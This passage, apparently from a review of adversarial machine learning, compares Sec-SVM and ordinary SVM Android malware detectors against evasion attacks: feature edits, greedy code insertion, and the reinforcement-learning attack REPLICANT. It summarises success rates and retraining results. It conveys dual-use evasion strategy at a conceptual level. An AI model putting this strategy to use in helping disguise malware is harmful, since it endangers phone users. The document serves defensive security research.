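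The largest weights were about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. If malware scored about the same in both, this would suggest that evading Sec-SVM takes about five times as many changes. Sec-SVM did better than that, probably because it had tighter limits on the weights of strings typical of harmless apps. Adding such a string lowered the score by less than 0.5. To lower it by the full 0.5, an attacker had to find a string that had the largest positive weight and could be removed.

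The attacks on the ordinary SVM also reused the same few strings across many apps. Averaged over all attack sizes, the attacker changed its most frequent target, a call connected with incoming text messages, with a probability of about 90%. Against Sec-SVM, the highest such probability was 40%. An attacker who finds a good edit against the ordinary SVM can therefore apply it to nearly all malware. The best edits against Sec-SVM were mostly removals, which work only in apps that contain the string.

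Sec-SVM's advantage was clearest against attackers who knew the weights or trained a substitute classifier on the second set of 30,000 apps. It was smaller against the mimicry attack, in which the attacker only imitates harmless apps, but that attack was less effective overall.

Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that Sec-SVM may not perform well enough against well-informed attackers. After fifteen edits, 40% of the malware gets through. They suggest retraining often and collecting training data from varied sources, so that attackers can't learn enough about the detector to evade it.

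### A test with an off-the-shelf tool

The researchers also tried an attack that used no knowledge of the detector. They ran about 1,500 malicious apps from two other collections through DexGuard, a commercial program that developers use to make apps hard to reverse-engineer. Using seven combinations of its functions, they produced about 10,500 disguised apps.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, every classifier detected at least 90% of the disguised malware, whichever combination the researchers used. Sec-SVM did about as well as the classifier that averages 50 SVMs, while the ordinary SVM usually did somewhat worse. The most effective function encrypted the app's classes but left the manifest mostly intact, so the classifiers could still use many strings to detect the malware.

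Two well-chosen edits hid 40% of malware from an ordinary SVM, but a defender who tested this kind of detector only with DexGuard would have concluded that it was robust. DexGuard makes many changes to an app, but they are not selected for their effect on the classifier's score. Some of the disguised apps also came from malware in the main collection, which may have made them easier to recognise.

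### Comparing five penalties

According to the theory of robust training, a penalty on the largest weight should work best against sparse attacks, and the standard squared penalty should work better against dense ones. In the paper on sparsity, Demontis and colleagues tested this in practice by comparing five SVMs: the standard SVM, the infinity-norm SVM, the 1-norm SVM, the octagonal SVM, and an elastic-net SVM, whose penalty is a weighted sum of the ℓ1 norm and half the squared ℓ2 norm.

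The spam data came from a public collection of about 75,000 emails, and the PDF data consisted of about 5,500 harmless and 6,000 malicious files. In each of five runs, the researchers drew 500 harmless and 500 malicious examples and used half of each for training. They measured the area under the ROC curve for false-alarm rates up to 10%, which summarizes detection across a range of thresholds.

The spammer could add or remove any of 200 words, while the PDF attacker could only increase the counts of 114 keywords. The infinity-norm SVM lost accuracy most slowly against both attackers as the number of changes grew.

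On the PDF data, the standard SVM had more even weights than the octagonal SVM but was easier to evade, so evenness ranked the two wrongly. Demontis and colleagues consider this negligible because the measure still helped them balance security against the number of zero weights. But it matters to a defender choosing between the two detectors, because choosing by evenness would mean picking the less secure one.

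The comparison may understate the effect of the penalties. The researchers tuned all five SVMs using a score that rewarded even weights as well as accuracy. A standard SVM tuned for accuracy alone might have been easier to evade than the one they tested.

The researchers illustrated dense attacks with handwritten digits, using an image of a 9 that the attacker wanted the classifier to read as an 8. Each pixel's brightness ranged from 0 to 255. The sparse attacker could change brightness by a total of 2,000 units across the image, enough to turn about eight pixels from black to white. The dense attacker could move the image by a Euclidean distance of 250, or about nine units per pixel if spread evenly over all 784 pixels.

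The infinity-norm and octagonal SVMs gave the image a safer score after the sparse attack, and the standard and elastic-net SVMs did so after the dense one. This agrees with the theory, but a single image is weak evidence. The researchers also compared raw scores between classifiers, but each classifier has its own scale, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the image is further from the boundary. A curve like those for spam and PDF files would have been more convincing.

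### Attacks on apps that still run

The Android study edited entries in a list of features. The researchers discussed which changes would be possible in a real app, but they didn't build the modified apps. Pierazzi and colleagues built such apps with a program that copies working code from harmless apps into malware. The program only adds code. The detector then finds harmless strings in the malware, which behaves as before.

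The attacker knows the detector's weights. The program chooses code that lowers the score, taking into account any suspicious strings that come with the code. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, to check that the apps still ran. This test catches serious damage but cannot confirm that every function still works.

The experiment used 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018, about two thirds of them for training. The test apps came from the same period as the training apps by design. If the test malware had been newer, it would have been impossible to tell whether an app got past the classifier because of the attack or because malware had changed since training.

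The researchers capped Sec-SVM's weights at 0.25, half the largest weight in the Android study, after deciding to accept a loss of at most 2% in AUC. Detection fell by much more. Without an attack, the ordinary SVM caught 5,330 of 5,952 malicious test apps (90%), while Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69%). These counts use each classifier's own threshold, so some of the gap may arise because Sec-SVM also flagged fewer harmless apps. Even so, a small change in AUC is a poor guide to the change in detection at the threshold a defender uses.

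The attack succeeded against both detectors with every app that the program managed to produce, whether the attacker aimed for a score just below the threshold or one well inside the range of harmless apps. An altered app took a few minutes to make on average. The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the underlying software tool failed, and it covers only malware that the detector caught before the attack.

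Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features. With weights capped at 0.25, an app that scores 1.8 needs at least eight new features, but one piece of code from a real app can add several at once. Because the attacker could keep adding features until the app evaded detection, the success rate didn't measure how much harder Sec-SVM made evasion. That rate corresponds to the far right of a detection curve, where both lines have reached zero.

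### An attack that learns from practice

Real attackers seldom know a detector's weights. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether attackers need to know them. Their attack, also called REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error.

The program first learns its strategy on a substitute detector that the attacker has trained on different apps. At each step, it either adds a piece of code from a harmless app to the malware or submits the result to the detector. It receives a reward if the detector labels the app harmless and a small penalty for every step. It then applies this strategy to new malware and a new detector. The new detector returns only "malicious" or "harmless", and the attacker can submit each app up to 20 times.

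McFadden and colleagues tested seven detectors, including the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM, with three lists of features, using 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained the detectors on apps from one year and attacked them with malware from the next. They ran 379,680 attack evaluations, each covering many apps.

The researchers used a list of code pieces from earlier studies, with the features each piece would add already calculated, rather than building a new file for each attack. This makes the experiment more realistic than flipping single features but less realistic than making working apps.

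Across all 1,764 combinations of substitute and target detector, REPLICANT got 78.8% of the malware past the target. When the substitute matched the target in type, features and training year, it got 96.6% through and needed an average of 3.6 submissions. Under these matched conditions, it got 98.2% past Sec-SVM and 99.1% past the ordinary SVM, a difference within the margin of error.

Two of the seven detectors resisted the attack better than Sec-SVM. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, still let through 93.3%, and DRMD, a detector that also uses reinforcement learning, let through 90.2%.

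The success rates cover only malware that every detector in the comparison had caught before the attack. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the larger problem of malware that detectors miss without any attack. When trained on apps from 2021, the seven detectors missed an average of 64% of unaltered malware from 2022 and 95% of that from 2024.

### Weak attacks flatter the defence

McFadden and colleagues ran several other attacks under the same conditions. The table shows how often some of them succeeded when the substitute matched the target.

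| Attack | Ordinary SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| Greedy choice of the code that lowers the score most | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Random code, dropped if it doesn't help | 84.0% | 73.5% |
| Random code, submitted at random times | 74.2% | 54.3% |
| Tree search over a smaller set of changes | 73.5% | 53.6% |
| AIMED-RL, a learning attack adapted from Windows malware | 72.0% | 45.7% |

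The greedy attack is based on the one by Pierazzi and colleagues. It succeeded almost every time against both detectors, even though here it had to use the weights of a substitute model.

Sec-SVM stops 46% of the malware attacked with random code, 20 percentage points more than the ordinary SVM. Its advantage is largest against AIMED-RL, at 26 points, but the two strongest attacks reduce it to less than one point. Defenders who test only with a weak attack can therefore measure a large benefit that a stronger attack would almost eliminate.

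The results were similar when the researchers labelled an app as malware only if at least four antivirus scanners flagged it, instead of two. REPLICANT and the greedy attack got all the malware past both SVMs. Random code succeeded in 91.0% of cases against the ordinary SVM and 74.5% against Sec-SVM, so the cap again looked more effective against the weak attack than against the strong ones.

Capping the weights still helps against weak attackers, since someone who inserts harmless code without much thought gets through less often. But a defender can't count on attackers being weak, because they can share tools and the greedy attack is simple.

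Another unreliable test uses malware altered to evade a different detector. McFadden and colleagues let REPLICANT alter apps to evade a substitute detector, then sent those apps to the target without further changes. On average over all combinations, 43.3% evaded the target, compared with 78.8% when the attack could keep altering the apps after each verdict from the target. Even when the substitute was of the same type as the target, only 59.4% of the apps altered for the substitute evaded the target, compared with 96.6% for the adaptive attack.

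The difference matters when testing a new detector with an existing collection of altered malware. The new detector may catch these apps only because they were altered to evade the old one. An attacker who receives the new detector's verdicts can then evade it with a few more additions. The tester therefore has to rerun the attack for each detector, including each new setting of the cap.

The measured drop in accuracy from a cap also depends on which apps are used for testing. McFadden and colleagues measured accuracy by the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct. In the first month after training, the ordinary SVM scored 81.7 out of 100 and Sec-SVM scored 78.7. Over a test period of up to three years, they averaged 25.8 and 24.7. The cap lowered the score by three points at first and about one later, while changes in apps over time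 lowered it by more than fifty.

### Retraining on attacked apps

Like Li and Vorobeychik, McFadden and colleagues retrained each detector on simulated attacks, repeating the process for 15 rounds. They then tested each detector against new attackers who could see its scores and submit as many apps as they liked.

The researchers ran this procedure once with the greedy attack and once with REPLICANT. The table shows the share of malware that still evaded the classifier after the last round.

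| Attack used in retraining | Attack used in the test | Ordinary SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 100.0% | 49.3% |
| Greedy | REPLICANT | 99.9% | 48.4% |
| REPLICANT | Greedy | 10.1% | 9.3% |
| REPLICANT | REPLICANT | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Retraining on greedy attacks did not help the ordinary SVM but halved the attackers' success against Sec-SVM. McFadden and colleagues explain that the greedy attack repeatedly uses the same small set of code pieces, so the retraining examples have little variety. An ordinary SVM may then learn to ignore those pieces and put large negative weights on other strings, which the next attacker can use. A cap on weights would limit that shift, which could explain why Sec-SVM improved.

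Retraining on REPLICANT's more varied attacks protected both detectors about equally well, so capping the feature weights added almost no protection. Retraining also lowered F1 scores in the first month, from 81.7 to 73.7 for the ordinary SVM and from 78.7 to 60.8 for Sec-SVM. Over the longer test period, however, the retrained Sec-SVM averaged 32.2, compared with 25.0 for the retrained ordinary SVM. The better choice depends on how soon the defender can train a replacement.

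Testing a retrained detector only with the attack used for retraining can hide serious weaknesses. After 15 rounds of retraining against the greedy attack, the random forest missed only 7.8% of malware modified by that attack, but 77.4% of malware modified by REPLICANT. For the SVMs, testing with either attack happened to lead to the same conclusion.

Retraining also depends on knowing which code an attacker might add. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues retrained the detectors using half of the available code pieces. REPLICANT succeeded with an average of 8.7% of malware across the seven detectors when it had only the same half, and 91.3% when it could use all the pieces. A cap, by contrast, limits the effect of each string regardless of which code contains it, though an attacker can still add enough strings to evade detection.

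Frequent retraining, which Demontis and colleagues had suggested, does little to stop attacks if the new training data contain none. Updating the detectors each month with 400 newly labelled apps raised their average F1 score from 26.7 to 49.8. But attackers who knew the detectors' scores still got 98.2% of malware past them, compared with 99.9% without the updates.

Adding a round of retraining on attacked apps to each monthly update kept the F1 score at 49.0 and reduced the attackers' success rate to 0.6%. However, these attackers kept the strategy they had learned at the start. In a similar setting without monthly updates, attackers who kept their original strategy succeeded with only 0.1% of malware after the detectors had been hardened, while attackers who learned a new one succeeded with 9.9%. Attackers who adapt to the monthly updates would therefore probably succeed more than 0.6%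 of the time.

### What Sec-SVM still adds

In all these tests, Sec-SVM reliably forced the attacker to change more features. In the Android study, the same loss of detection took fifteen edits instead of two, and the attack on working apps also had to add more features to get past Sec-SVM. The cap did not stop attackers who could choose the best code and keep adding it. The extra work protects the classifier only to the extent that it breaks the app, leaves visible traces or takes too long. One attack took minutes per app, which suggests that time alone is a weak obstacle.

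The REPLICANT study doesn't show how much extra work is involved, because it counts submissions to the detector, not the strings added between them. The program can take up to 100 steps per app in training, and each piece of code it adds may contain several strings. Sec-SVM could therefore require twice as many additions as the ordinary SVM and still have nearly the same success rate in the table. A more informative test would limit the number of pieces of code added and plot detection against that limit, with both detectors set to the same false-alarm rate.

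Such a test should also limit positive and negative weights separately. McFadden and colleagues gave Sec-SVM the same limit of 0.5 in both directions, although their attackers could only add code and so benefited only from negative weights. A tighter limit on negative weights, like the one in the Android study, would force such attackers to add more strings, but the test would also have to measure the resulting increase in false alarms or missed malware.
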